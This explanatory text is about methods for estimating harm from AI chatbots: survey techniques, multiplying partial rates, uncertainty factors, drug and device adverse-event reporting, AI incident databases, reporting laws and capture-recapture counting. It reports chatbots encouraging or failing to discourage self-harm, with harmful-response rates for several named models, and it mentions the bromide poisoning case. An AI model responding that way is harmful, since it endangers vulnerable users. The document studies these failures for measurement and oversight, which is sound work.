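Some people won't admit what they did, even in a confidential survey. West Health found that 18% of recent users had turned to AI partly because they were too embarrassed to talk to a person. These users may be just as reluctant to tell an interviewer that they treated a sexual infection on a chatbot's advice.

A list experiment lets respondents answer without revealing whether they acted on the advice. Researchers randomly divide them into two groups. One group sees four harmless statements, such as "I took a vitamin last month". The other sees the same four plus a sensitive one, such as "I stopped taking a prescribed medicine because of a chatbot's advice". Respondents in both groups report only how many of the statements are true for them. If the averages are 1.90 and 1.98, the difference of 0.08 implies that the sensitive statement is true for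 8% of people.

The method works only if people count honestly and the extra statement doesn't change how they count the others. Researchers also need to choose the harmless statements so that few people would answer "all" or "none", because someone who says that all five are true has revealed the secret.

The list experiment protects privacy but gives a much less precise estimate. If the counts in each group have a standard deviation of about 1, a survey with 1,000 people in each group has a margin of error of almost nine percentage points, so an estimate of 8% is compatible with zero. Asking the same 2,000 people directly would give a margin of about 1.2 points, if they told the truth. A list experiment would need about 19,000 people in each group to reduce its margin to two points. A very large national survey could conceivably include that many, but a survey of a few hundred users whom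 doctors have identified as having received a wrong answer could not.

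## Multiplying partial rates into a total

With a figure for each of the four steps, an investigator can estimate how many people suffered excess harm by multiplying:

people exposed × error rate × reliance rate for wrong answers × chance of excess harm after acting

Suppose, using invented figures, that a million people each ask a chatbot one question about a medicine. If 5% of the answers are wrong, 50,000 people receive wrong advice. If 40% of them act on it, that is 20,000 people. Suppose 3% of those 20,000 then fall ill, when 1% would have fallen ill anyway. Acting on the wrong advice raised the risk by 2 percentage points, so it harmed an estimated 400 people.

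Each rate has to describe the people who remain after the previous step, so an average reliance rate for all answers can't be used if people rely on wrong answers more or less often than on right ones. The estimate of lives shortened by missed breast screening also came from multiplying rates, but with fewer steps.

### Matching the units

Each rate also has to be multiplied by a count of the same unit. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.05% of messages contained explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. Multiplying the 0.15% by a number of messages, or the 0.05% by a number of users, would give a meaningless total.

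ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is at least 1.2 million people a week. By February 2026 it had more than 900 million, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), and 0.15% of that would be 1.35 million if the share had not changed. Multiplying 1.2 million by 52 gives 62 million user-weeks a year, in which someone who has such conversations in 20 different weeks counts 20 times. The number of different people could be anywhere from 1.2 million, if the same people return every week, to 62 million, if nobody returns.

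Many people return to chatbots for support or advice. In *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* (2026), a survey of 202 people with mental health concerns, 45% had used AI for emotional support often or very often in the past year. HealthDay's *Nearly 1 in 5 Young People Turn to AI Chatbots* (2026) reported that nearly 43% of young Americans who seek mental health advice from chatbots do so at least monthly. Neither figure shows how many weeks a typical person appears in. The company could find out by counting the different accounts involved over a year.

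Wrong answers also outnumber the people misled, because repeat users can get more than one. If a million people each ask ten questions and 5% of the answers are wrong at random, there will be 500,000 wrong answers. Each person has about a 60% chance (0.95¹⁰) of getting ten right answers, so about 400,000 people will get at least one wrong answer.

### An estimate of poor responses to suicidal users

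*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often chatbots in the United States encouraged suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or failed to discourage them. No company publishes that number, so the paper multiplies figures from several partial sources.

| Input | Value |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT's weekly users worldwide | 140 million in January 2024, 300 million in January 2025, about 850 million in December 2025 |
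| Share of those users in the US | About 18% |
| ChatGPT's share of web traffic to chatbots | Roughly 75%, falling to 60% |
| Weekly users with a relevant conversation | 0.15% throughout |
| Share of responses that were poor | 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, 8% from October |

For January 2024, 18% of 140 million is about 25 million American ChatGPT users. Dividing by 75% to include other chatbots gives 34 million, and 0.15% of those is about 50,000 people a week. For December 2025, the same steps give 243 million weekly users and about 365,000 people a week. The researchers estimated the missing months by linear interpolation, multiplied each month's figure by the share of poor responses, and added up the results.

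The paper gives only yearly totals, but redoing the calculation reproduces them and shows roughly how 2025 divides up.

| Period | Relevant conversations | Poor responses assumed | Conversations with a poor response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 4 million | 60% | 2.4 million |
| January to July 2025 | 5.3 million | 60% | 3.2 million |
| August and September 2025 | 2.4 million | 20% | 0.5 million |
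| October to December 2025 | 4.3 million | 8% | 0.3 million |
| All of 2025 | 12 million | 33% on average | 4 million |

The paper labels the last column "harm", but the column counts poor responses. It doesn't show how many people acted on one, or how many of those people would otherwise have been safe. The calculation therefore covers only the exposure and error rate terms of the formula.

The "conversations" are really user-weeks, as Mengesha and colleagues partly acknowledge when they note that one user may have several conversations. The 12 million for 2025 could represent as few as 365,000 people. It looks implausible that they were 12 million different people, because nearly everyone with suicidal thoughts would have had to tell a chatbot about them. Headway, a mental healthcare company, cites a government figure that 5.3% of US adults, or about 14 million people, had suicidal thoughts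 over a full year. Three million people appearing in four weeks each would be more plausible.

### Testing the inputs

The shares of poor responses are the weakest input. They come from OpenAI's tests, which used conversations chosen because they were likely to provoke bad responses. OpenAI warned that the error rates "are not representative of average production traffic" and later repeated the warning for its voice models. Mengesha and colleagues nevertheless apply the rates to every relevant conversation. They also had to estimate some percentages, because OpenAI published them only as graphs or relative changes.

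The 60% rate for GPT-4o, the older model, matters most because it accounts for the whole 2024 total and about four-fifths of the 2025 total. It is also hard to reconcile with another result in the same OpenAI post. When clinicians judged responses to challenging conversations about self-harm and suicide, they found that the October version of GPT-5 gave 52% fewer undesired answers than GPT-4o, whereas a fall from 60% to 8% would be an 87% reduction.

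If the 8% is right and the clinicians' comparison holds, GPT-4o's rate was 8% ÷ 0.48, or about 17%. Using that rate and changing nothing else cuts the 2024 total from 2.4 million to about 670,000, and the 2025 total from 4 million to about 1.7 million. The 17% isn't reliable either. The clinicians judged a different set of responses and agreed with each other only 71% to 77% of the time. They were also still judging hard cases, so the rate in ordinary conversations may well be lower.

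The total also depends on whether poor responses include failures to discourage self-harm or only active encouragement. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examined how chatbots responded when users expressed suicidal or self-harm thoughts. The chatbots discouraged self-harm in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated it in 9.9%. The share of poor responses is therefore about 44% by the broad definition and 10% by the narrow one. Both figures are rough because the study had only 69 such messages, but the choice of definition changes the total about fourfold.

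The estimate of exposures is also uncertain because it relies on OpenAI's detector. It could be too low, because the 0.15% covers only explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, whereas the paper covers anyone seeking support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. False alarms could make it too high, and OpenAI says it has to tolerate some to catch enough real cases. If the detector wrongly flagged 0.1% of users each week, two-thirds of the 0.15% would be false alarms.

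Other companies' chatbots may respond differently from ChatGPT. Stamatis and colleagues gave the mental health chatbot Ash and several general-purpose models the same prompts about suicide and self-harm. The share of harmful responses was 0.4% for Ash, 8.2% for Gemini 3 Flash, 12.5% for DeepSeek V3 and 44% for OpenAI's GPT-5.1. The rate for a single model may also vary with its instructions. In *SAFE-Teen*, telling chatbots they might be talking to a teenager cut the overall failure rate from 43.3% to 24.9%.

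The figure of 243 million weekly users also seems too high to be a count of people. The survey by Kikuchi and colleagues implies that only about half of American adults, or roughly 140 million, used chatbots at all in June 2026. Dividing by ChatGPT's share of web traffic probably counts many people more than once because they use several chatbots.

### How uncertainty multiplies

Mengesha and colleagues describe the doubt about each quantity with an uncertainty factor. A factor of two means that the 95% range runs from half the estimate to double it. Halving and doubling are equal steps on a logarithmic scale, which suits this problem because multiplying numbers means adding their logarithms. If the errors in the inputs are independent, the factor u for the whole product follows from the factors for the inputs:

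ln u = √((ln u₁)² + (ln u₂)² + (ln u₃)² + …)

Suppose each of the four inputs behind the invented estimate of 400 people could be too high or too low by a factor of two. The logarithm of 2 is 0.69, and the formula gives 1.39, which is the logarithm of 4, so the range is 100 to 1,600 people. The range isn't wider because some of the errors usually offset each other. If all four inputs were too high by a factor of two, the true number would be 25, and if all were too low, it would be 6,400. The errors could all go in the same direction if the inputs came from the same unrepresentative group of users.

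The least certain input accounts for most of the uncertainty in the total. If investigators know the chance of excess harm only to within a factor of ten, and the other three inputs to within a factor of two, they know the total to within a factor of about 13. Knowing the other three exactly would reduce that factor only to ten.

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates what copyright violations might cost a medium-sized chatbot platform. It multiplies about 3 million queries a year by a 1% chance that a query tries to get round the safeguards, a 1% chance that the attempt works, a one-in-1,000 chance of legal liability and a typical award of about $32,000. The result is about $10,000 a year.

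They offer this estimate as an illustration, partly because nobody knows how many such queries concern copyright. But they use the middle award on a logarithmic scale, and calculating an expected yearly cost requires the average. The awards mostly ranged from $345 to $2.9 million. If they followed a log-normal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale), a few very large awards would raise the average to about 13 times the middle value, and the expected yearly cost would be about 13 times the estimate.

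### Using known cases as a floor

If investigators had confirmed 250 cases in the invented medicine example, they could rule out the part of its range from 100 to 250. The method in the paper by Mengesha and colleagues would then raise the middle estimate from 400 to about 500, with a range of roughly 260 to 1,740. If they had confirmed only three cases, the estimate would hardly change.

The floor barely constrained the self-harm estimate. The researchers had an AI model search the AI Incident Database, which turned up two matching cases in 2024, compared with an estimate of 2.4 million poor responses. For 2025, the search produced 12 matching entries and a count of between 10,014 and 110,025 cases. Nearly all of those cases came from two entries that described broad patterns, one of them about OpenAI's statement on how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. A floor built from such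 an entry is neither a count of confirmed cases nor independent of the estimate it is supposed to limit.

A similar database run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, returned 77 matches for 2025. Removing duplicates and general stories left three individual cases, which involved four instances of harm. The harms were suicides and other acts of self-harm, so they also come at a later step than the poor responses in the estimate.

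### When to give no estimate

The paper sorts evidence into four tiers and bases confidence in the overall result on the weaker of the two estimates, harm or exposure.

| Tier | Method | Example in the paper |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read the number from an authoritative source | The 537 crashes of automated vehicles reported to the US regulator for 2024, and 1,021 for 2025 |
| 2 | Combine partial sources | The estimate of poor responses about self-harm |
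| 3 | Ask experts for a plausible range | Wrongful arrests caused by facial recognition errors, for which the researchers said experts were needed |
| 4 | Abstain | Data breaches at large financial firms caused by AI-assisted attacks |

Abstention applies when the experts cannot agree, or when the top of the plausible range is more than 100 times the bottom. Multiplying many uncertain inputs can quickly produce a range that wide. Four independent inputs, each with an uncertainty factor of three, give an 81-fold range, and a fifth makes it about 137-fold.

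The self-harm estimate avoids this partly because it stops at poor responses. To estimate how many people were harmed, an investigator would have to know how many different people received those responses, how many acted on them and how many would otherwise have been safe. OpenAI's figures include none of these numbers. The paper's rule would require the investigator to abstain unless experts could agree on a reasonably narrow range. The investigator could still publish the floor and list the missing rates, so regulators would at least know what data to ask for.

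### Whether trends are more reliable than totals

Mengesha and colleagues put more weight on the direction of change than on the totals. They argue that a stable bias cancels when the same method covers two periods:

measured change = true change × (bias in the later period ÷ bias in the earlier one)

If both years' totals are ten times too high, the ratio between them is still right. By the paper's figures, poor responses grew by a factor of about 1.7 and exposures by a factor of 3, so poor responses per exposure fell to about 0.55 of their earlier level. (The paper prints this as 3/1.7 = 0.55, which inverts the fraction but doesn't change the conclusion.) The paper calls the pattern "mitigating" because each conversation became safer even though the number of poor responses rose.

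The researchers gave the two totals for poor responses an uncertainty factor of two and the two exposure totals a factor of 1.5. Together, these give the ratio of 0.55 a 95% range of about 0.18 to 1.7, so an increase remains possible. Their model gives a weight of 58.6% to "mitigating" and 9.8% to "escalating", in which exposure and harm per exposure both rise, while the remaining 31.6% is unclassifiable.

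The argument about stable bias works well for some inputs, but it may not apply to the 0.15% of users estimated to have suicidal conversations. An error in that figure leaves the trend unchanged only if it is proportionally the same in both years. RAND's *Nearly 1 in 5 U.S. Adolescents and Young Adults Use AI Chatbots* (2026) found that the share of people aged 12 to 21 who had used chatbots for mental health advice rose from 13.1% to 19.2% in a year. Some of that rise is growth in chatbot use. But if the share of users with suicidal conversations had risen in about the same proportion, from 0.10% to 0.15%, exposures would have grown 4.5-fold instead of threefold, and poor responses 2.5-fold.

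The fall in poor responses per exposure is more open to doubt, because it essentially restates OpenAI's test results and doesn't come from an independent count of harm. The researchers calculated poor responses by multiplying exposures by assumed rates based on those tests, so dividing by exposures just gives back the average rate, 60% in 2024 and 33% in 2025.

Those tests can exaggerate improvement because OpenAI built some of them around cases that its existing models were handling badly. Suppose an old and a new model each fail in 5% of real conversations, independently of each other. On a test made up only of the old model's failures, the old model would fail 100% of the time and the new one 5%. The test would show a 20-fold improvement, even though both models fail equally often in real conversations.

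Some evidence points to real progress. OpenAI estimated from live traffic that the October version of GPT-5 gave 65% fewer responses about self-harm that fell short of its standards than the August version, which is close to the paper's drop from 20% to 8%. But OpenAI's post has no live-traffic figure for GPT-4o. If GPT-4o's rate was 17%, as the clinicians' comparison implies, poor responses per exposure would fall only from 17% in 2024 to 14% in 2025.

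Changing the test can also create or erase a trend. In October 2025, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gave the August and October versions scores of 0.874 and 0.933 for conversations involving self-harm intent, an apparent fall in the failure rate from 12.6% to 6.7%. About two weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) gave both versions 0.893 in the same category, using conversations it described as new and more challenging. The scores in that category no longer showed an improvement, although those for requests for self-harm instructions still rose.

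Results from tests and live traffic can move in opposite directions. The November document reports that GPT-5.1 Thinking did slightly worse than its predecessor in tests of emotional reliance, where users become unhealthily attached to the chatbot, but better in live traffic. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) reports a 50% improvement in safe responses in long conversations about suicide and self-harm, but this figure also comes from tests of challenging cases and may not match the change in live traffic.

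ChatGPT's share of the market was also falling, so any error from treating other chatbots like ChatGPT had more effect in 2025 than in 2024. Suppose other companies' chatbots had 40% of the market from August and kept giving poor responses 60% of the time while ChatGPT improved. The 2025 total would be about 5.3 million instead of 4 million, and the rate per exposure would have fallen to 44% instead of 33%.

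Estimating the trend more reliably would require random samples of real conversations from both years and from several companies, graded by the same people using the same standard.

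## What reports of harm can show

Investigators can also start with reports from people who think a product harmed them. Regulators of medicines and medical devices have collected such reports for decades. A few reports can reveal a new danger, but even thousands can't show how many people it has harmed. There is no comparable system for chatbots, and most of what the public knows about the harm they do comes from the news.

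### How regulators watch medicines and devices

A trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000. Regulators therefore keep looking for harm after a product goes on sale, a practice called post-market surveillance.

Drug regulators rely partly on voluntary reports. As MHRA's *Overview of Signal Detection and Disproportionality* explains, the UK set up its Yellow Card scheme in 1964 after the thalidomide disaster, in which a drug for morning sickness caused severe birth defects. One of the scheme's main purposes is to find unknown reactions. Health professionals and patients can report any reaction they suspect, so some of the reported events would have happened without the medicine. The Patient Safety Commissioner's *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated* gives the example of calciphylaxis, a dangerous build-up of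 calcium in small blood vessels, where a small number of reports led to action.

Under the rules in the US Food and Drug Administration's *Medical Device Reporting (MDR)*, a manufacturer must tell the agency when it learns that its device may have contributed to a death or serious injury. It must also report a malfunction that hurt nobody if a repeat would be likely to kill or seriously injure someone. A similar rule for chatbots would cover dangerous answers that users ignored.

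Hospitals and nursing homes must report deaths to both the FDA and the manufacturer, but they usually have to report serious injuries only to the manufacturer. They have ten working days to file either report, according to the FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements*. Doctors' offices are exempt. Manufacturers submit more than 95% of the reports in MAUDE, the FDA's device database, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. The agency depends heavily on companies to report their own products' failures.

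Regulators can also search health records for harm that nobody has reported. The FDA's Sentinel system does this mainly with insurance claims. *An Assessment of the Sentinel System (2022 to 2024)* (Sentinel Operations Center, 2025) put the number of people currently adding data at 128.7 million. After reading about a baby whose blood sugar fell dangerously low during treatment with nadolol, a beta-blocker, the FDA used Sentinel to measure how often this happened to children on beta-blockers. It later approved a warning on the label. The FDA could measure this because claims record both prescriptions and diagnoses. Claims don't record questions to ChatGPT, so Sentinel could not identify the people who had asked them.

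| System | Source of information | What it can detect |
|---|---|---|
| FAERS, now part of AEMS | Reports about medicines in the US | New side effects and medication errors |
| MAUDE | Reports about devices in the US, mostly from manufacturers | Faults, injuries and deaths that may involve a device |
| Yellow Card | Reports from UK professionals, patients and companies | New side effects and problems with devices |
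| Sentinel | US insurance claims and some health records | Whether a suspected reaction is more common among people who take a drug |

In March 2026, the FDA began merging its databases into the Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS). The old databases together received about 6 million reports a year. The FDA planned to move MAUDE into AEMS in May. Morgan Lewis' *Adverse Events Centralized* (2026) notes that the launch did not change what companies have to report.

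### Why the number of reports is not the number of cases

The FDA receives more than 2 million device reports a year, but it warns that these reports alone can't establish incidence, the number of new cases in a population over a given period. Many cases go unreported, some reports are inaccurate, and nobody has confirmed that the device caused each event. The agency also doesn't know how often people use each device. A chatbot with 300 reports could still be much safer than one with 30 if it has 100 times as many users. Reed Smith's *FDA launching unified adverse event monitoring system* quotes the FDA's warning against using AEMS data alone to compare rates between products or over time.

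Researchers can estimate how many cases go unreported by searching intensively for them in a hospital or region, then checking which ones reached the regulator. Hazell and Shakir's *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (2006), the best-known review of such studies, covered 37 studies from 12 countries. In the median study, 94% of reactions had gone unreported, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

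Doctors don't reliably report even serious drug reactions. In five studies of general practice, the median unreported share was 95% for all reactions and 80% for the more serious ones. In five hospital studies, the median was 95% for serious reactions. In the 19 studies of a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, it was 85%.

Later evidence makes a single figure look even less useful. The 2022 review *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* describes a Canadian study of 674 episodes of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a reaction in which large areas of skin die and peel away. Only 4% reached the national reporting programme. But staff at one Australian centre had reported 71.6% of 81 cases of severe skin reactions.

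*Empirical estimation of under-reporting in the U.S. Food and Drug Administration* (Alatawi and Hansen, 2017) divided the number of reports by the number of events expected from each drug's use. The ratio ranged from 0.01% to 44% for statins, depending on the reaction, and from 0.002% to more than 100% for biologics (medicines made from living cells). *Comparison of hospital episodes with ‘drug‐induced’ disorders* (Barrow, Waller and Wise, 2006) compared Yellow Cards with hospital admissions for 20 types of reaction and found ratios from 0% to 130%.

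A true reporting fraction can't exceed 100%. Where the ratio is higher, some reports were duplicates or gave the wrong cause, or the researchers' count of true cases was too low. The same errors could affect the ratios below 100%, where nobody would notice them.

Publicity can change the reporting fraction quickly. McAdams, Staffa and Dal Pan (2008) studied rhabdomyolysis, a breakdown of muscle tissue that statins occasionally cause, in *Estimating the extent of reporting to FDA*. They estimated the number of national cases by multiplying the rate of hospital cases among statin users in one population by national use, then compared that estimate with the number of reports the FDA had received. The reporting fraction was 5.0% for atorvastatin, 14.2% for simvastatin and 31.2% for cerivastatin.

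The share of cerivastatin cases reported to the FDA rose from 14.8% to 35.0% after doctors received a letter warning them about the risk. If there had been 1,000 cases before the letter and 1,000 after it, the FDA would have received 148 reports and then 350, and the danger would seem to have more than doubled. News coverage of a lawsuit against a chatbot company could have the same effect.

### Scaling up from the reports

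Investigators who know the reporting fraction can use it to estimate the number of cases:

cases = reports ÷ reporting fraction

In Hazell and Shakir's review, the median share of cases that went unreported was 94%. If 6% of cases are reported, 60 reports imply 1,000 cases. The middle half of the studies had reporting fractions from 2% to 18%. At 2%, the same 60 reports imply 3,000 cases, and at 18% they imply about 330, so the choice between typical studies can change the estimate ninefold.

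Chance variation in the number of reports matters much less. A regulator that averages 60 reports a year could easily receive 46 one year and 77 the next. If 6% of cases are reported, those counts would imply about 770 and 1,280 cases.

Small errors in the reporting fraction change the estimate most when the fraction is low. Lowering it from 6% to 5% raises the estimate from 1,000 to 1,200, but lowering it from 2% to 1% raises the estimate from 3,000 to 6,000.

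The formula also counts each report as a true case involving a different person. If ten of the 60 reports are duplicates and 14 describe illnesses that the product didn't cause, 36 are left, and dividing by 6% gives 600 cases. This estimate is right only if whoever measured the 6% also removed duplicates and unrelated illnesses.

### Why the drug figures may not fit chatbots

No one appears to have measured a reporting fraction for chatbots, and the circumstances are too different to apply the 6% to them. A doctor who finds muscle breakdown in a patient on statins can see the prescription, probably knows about the reaction and has an official form to fill in. A doctor treating a stroke usually has no clue that a chatbot was involved.

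Even for medicines, under-reporting of harm is strongly linked to what health professionals know and think about reporting, according to an earlier review cited in *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (2023).

Mengesha and colleagues list six stages that a case has to pass before it appears in a public database of AI incidents. Someone has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it and report it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the case has to fit its definition of an incident. If 70% of the remaining cases pass each stage, about 12% reach the database, and 60 entries imply about 510 cases. If only 30% pass each stage, 0.07% reach it, and the same 60 entries imply about 82,000.

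The reporting fraction is therefore probably lower for chatbots than for medicines, but perhaps not for every kind of harm. A teenager's suicide that leads to a lawsuit may be much more likely to reach a database than a mild overdose.

Researchers could roughly measure the fraction of harm that gets reported by checking how many of the 38 harmful cases that Olsen and colleagues found in Danish psychiatric notes also reached a public database. If one had, the fraction would be 2.6%, with a 95% interval from under 0.1% to about 14%. This figure would apply only to harm serious enough for a psychiatric service to notice. An investigator who has only the drug figures should present the resulting estimate as an illustration, because the true number could easily be ten times higher.

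### Finding unusual patterns in reports

Regulators have a way to learn from reports without knowing the reporting fraction. They check whether one kind of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a product, which they call disproportionality. The simplest measure is the proportional reporting ratio, or PRR. Here is an invented example:

| Reports about | Liver injury | Everything else | Total | Share that are liver injury |
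|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug A | 20 | 380 | 400 | 5% |
| All other drugs | 1,000 | 99,000 | 100,000 | 1% |

PRR = (20 ÷ 400) ÷ (1,000 ÷ 100,000) = 5

Liver injury is five times as common among reports about drug A as among reports about other drugs, so the proportional reporting ratio (PRR) is 5. If drug A were typical, the regulator would expect about four such reports instead of 20. Under a rule of thumb that UK researchers published in 2001, a pattern deserves a closer look if there are at least three reports, the PRR is at least 2, and a chi-squared test gives a value of at least 4, which suggests that chance is an unlikely explanation. Regulators call such a pattern a signal. Experts then read the reports to see whether the drug is a plausible cause.

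The PRR cannot give the number of people harmed. If doctors report one case in ten, the 20 reports about drug A represent 200 liver injuries, and if they report one in 1,000, they represent 20,000. The PRR is 5 in both cases, as long as doctors report everything else at the same rate, so it is useful when the reporting fraction is unknown.

The PRR can also change even if the number of injuries stays the same. If patients stopped reporting 300 headaches caused by drug A, its 20 liver reports would be 20% of the remaining 100, and the PRR would rise to 20. If news coverage instead prompted 20 more reports of old liver injuries, the PRR would rise to about 9.5.

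A chatbot company could use the same method on user complaints. If 6% of complaints about a new model concerned medicines, compared with 2% for older models, the ratio of 3 would be a good reason to read those conversations. Outsiders can't easily do this because, as Reiter notes, companies treat user feedback as commercially sensitive.

### How public collections find AI cases

The AI Incident Database relies on people to send in cases, and editors decide which to include. When Mengesha and colleagues examined it in 2026, it held 1,460 incidents and had received 5,866 submissions. Of those submissions, 4,932 came from 123 named contributors, an average of about 40 each. Most contributors submit articles they happen to come across, so the database's contents depend on what journalists cover and what a small group of people read.

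The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor collects news automatically and uses AI models to sort it. It held 9,218 incidents and 5,312 hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to an incident. It groups articles within a four-day window, so a follow-up story a month later may appear as a new event. One lawsuit could become three incidents if it makes news when the family files it, when the company responds and when a judge rules.

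Duplicates can distort trends as well as totals. The search by Mengesha and colleagues returned eight self-harm matches for 2024 and 77 for 2025, which suggested an almost tenfold increase. Those matches came down to one case for 2024 and three for 2025.

Some entries don't describe a particular event. The AI-generated summary of the OECD's *AI Chatbots Facilitate Violence and Harm, Raise Mental Health and Safety Concerns* combines several investigations, which cover both help with planning attacks and harmful advice to mental health patients. The explanation for classifying the entry as an incident cites a study about wrong medical advice. Counting the entry as one case would be meaningless, and it gives no number of people to use instead.

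The AI Incident Database's entry for the bromide poisoning is careful but easy to misread. It groups five reports under one incident. Four are the original case report and news stories about it, and the fifth is an Indian newspaper article about doctors in Hyderabad warning patients not to rely on AI. The entry is dated 5 August 2025, when the case report came out, but the man was in hospital in 2024, according to an editor's note, so a chart of incidents by entry date would put the harm in the wrong year.

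The Human Line Project publishes stories that people send in, along with some from the media. The submitted stories can include details that never reach a newspaper, but most people don't know the project exists, and Reiter doesn't know whether its stories are representative. Psychiatric Times' *Preliminary Report on Chatbot Iatrogenic Dangers* (2025) searched academic databases and the press for harm from about 30 chatbots, and calls the result "necessarily anecdotal". It mixes real cases with tests, including one in which a psychiatrist posed as a suicidal 14-year-old. The tests show what a chatbot might say to a child, but an investigator has to exclude them when counting people harmed.

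All these collections over-represent dramatic events, especially those reported in English. A man who spends six months on a useless diet for his diabetes is unlikely to appear in any of them.

### Which AI incidents companies must report

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data about its performance throughout its lifetime. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the article doesn't specify how to analyse the data. Article 73 requires the provider to report serious incidents, normally within 15 days of learning about them, or 10 days if someone has died. Serious incidents include deaths and serious harm to health that the system caused directly or indirectly. Organisations that use the system, such as hospitals, must tell the provider about any they find.

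Both articles apply only to high-risk systems. The Digital Omnibus postponed the main rules for those systems until December 2027 or August 2028, so companies will probably report little under Article 73 before then. Article 55 matters more for general chatbots because it requires companies to report serious incidents involving their most capable general-purpose models, whether or not giving health advice counts as a high-risk use.

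| Law | Who must report | What they must report | To whom | From when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | Serious incidents | The authority in the country where the incident happened | In practice, December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Serious incidents | The EU's AI Office | August 2025 |
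| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Critical safety incidents | The state's Office of Emergency Services | January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Similar safety incidents | New York State | January 2027 |

If the man who ate bromide had lived in the EU, his three weeks in hospital could well have counted as serious harm to health. But OpenAI would first have had to hear about the case and decide that ChatGPT had probably contributed. If a user took a double dose of a medicine and felt sick for a day, that harm would probably not count. Mengesha and colleagues criticize the definition for leaving out many harms that most people would consider serious.

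The two American laws are aimed at disasters. SB 53 covers thefts of a model and losses of control that injure people, and harm from "catastrophic risks". A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, and must arise in certain ways, such as the model helping to make a biological weapon. If a chatbot gave the same wrong dose to 1,000 people and they fell ill separately, the company would probably not have to report it under SB 53.

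None of these laws requires governments to publish the individual reports, so outside researchers may not be able to check them for duplicates or compare them with other lists of cases. In May 2026, Mengesha and colleagues knew of no other jurisdiction that required AI incidents to be reported.

### Reports about AI medical devices

Some medical AI, such as software that looks for signs of a stroke on brain scans, already falls under device law. In the UK, MHRA's *About the Yellow Card scheme* lists software, apps and artificial intelligence among the medical devices the scheme covers. A general chatbot is probably outside the compulsory rules if its maker doesn't intend it for medical use.

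Even where reporting is compulsory, reports often don't show whether the AI failed. *Artificial intelligence related safety issues associated with FDA medical device reports* (Handley et al., 2024) reviewed 429 reports about devices that use AI. It judged that 108 of the problems (25%) might be related to the AI, while another 148 reports (34%) contained too little information to tell. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic et al., 2025) examined data on about 950 AI devices from MAUDE, the FDA's database of device reports, and concluded that the current system cannot properly assess their safety.

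Reports can also arrive late. Manufacturers normally have 30 days to send them, or five working days for certain high-risk events. In a study of medical devices in general, covered by RAPS, nearly a third of reports were late or lacked the dates needed to tell.

The staff who use a device may also have no reason to suspect a fault. A nurse can see that an infusion pump has stopped, but if software misses a small stroke, the scan appears normal, and the hospital may discover the mistake only if another doctor looks at the scan again.

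## Estimating unreported cases from two overlapping lists

Dividing the number of reports by the reporting fraction gives the number of cases, but only if someone has measured that fraction. If no one has, an investigator with two separate lists of cases can estimate it from the number of people on both. The smaller the share of cases that appear on both lists, the more cases are probably missing from both.

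Statisticians call this method capture-recapture because it was first used to count animals. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* (Gjertsen, Lund and Wergeland, 2022) traces it to Johannes Petersen, a Dane who used it in the 1890s to estimate the number of plaice in a fjord. Researchers have applied it to people since the 1940s.

### The formula

Suppose list A has 200 people, list B has 150, and 50 are on both. List B includes 50 of the 200 people on list A, or 25%. If it also includes 25% of everyone harmed, the total is 150 / 0.25 = 600. The two lists together include 300 different people, so another 300 would be on neither.

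In general, let A and B be the numbers of cases on the two lists, m the number on both, and N the unknown total. If list B catches the same share of list A's cases as of all cases, then

m ÷ A = B ÷ N

and rearranging gives

N = A × B ÷ m

Each list's reporting fraction is therefore the share of the other list's cases that it contains.

When the overlap is small, this formula tends to overestimate the total. Suppose two lists have 20 and 15 cases, and the true total is 60, so that on average five people are on both. If chance leaves only three on both, the estimate is 100, which is 40 too high. If chance puts seven on both, it is 43, which is only 17 too low. If nobody is on both, the formula divides by zero. Chapman's correction reduces this problem by adding one to each count:

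N = (A + 1) × (B + 1) ÷ (m + 1) − 1

With three people on both lists this gives 83, and with seven it gives 41. In the first example it gives 594 instead of 600. The usual 95% interval extends on each side by

1.96 × √[(A + 1)(B + 1)(A − m)(B − m) ÷ ((m + 1)²(m + 2))]

which in that example is 114, for a range of 480 to 708. The interval allows only for chance in how many people end up on both lists.

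### Work injuries in Sweden

*Under-reporting of non-fatal occupational injuries* (Kreshpaj, Bodin and colleagues, 2021) used two sources for 2013. Employers must report injuries to the first, the national register, once an employee has told them. Workers report injuries themselves to the second, an insurance company owned by unions and employers' organisations. The researchers linked the records by personal identity number and treated two reports within seven days of each other as the same injury.

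The register had 70,063 injuries and the insurer had 44,075, with 31,189 on both lists:

70,063 × 44,075 ÷ 31,189 = 99,010

The lists contain 82,949 different injuries, so about 16,000, or 16% of the total, are on neither. The register holds about 71% of the total. Because so many injuries appear on both lists, chance has little effect on the estimate, and the interval for the total runs from about 98,600 to 99,500.

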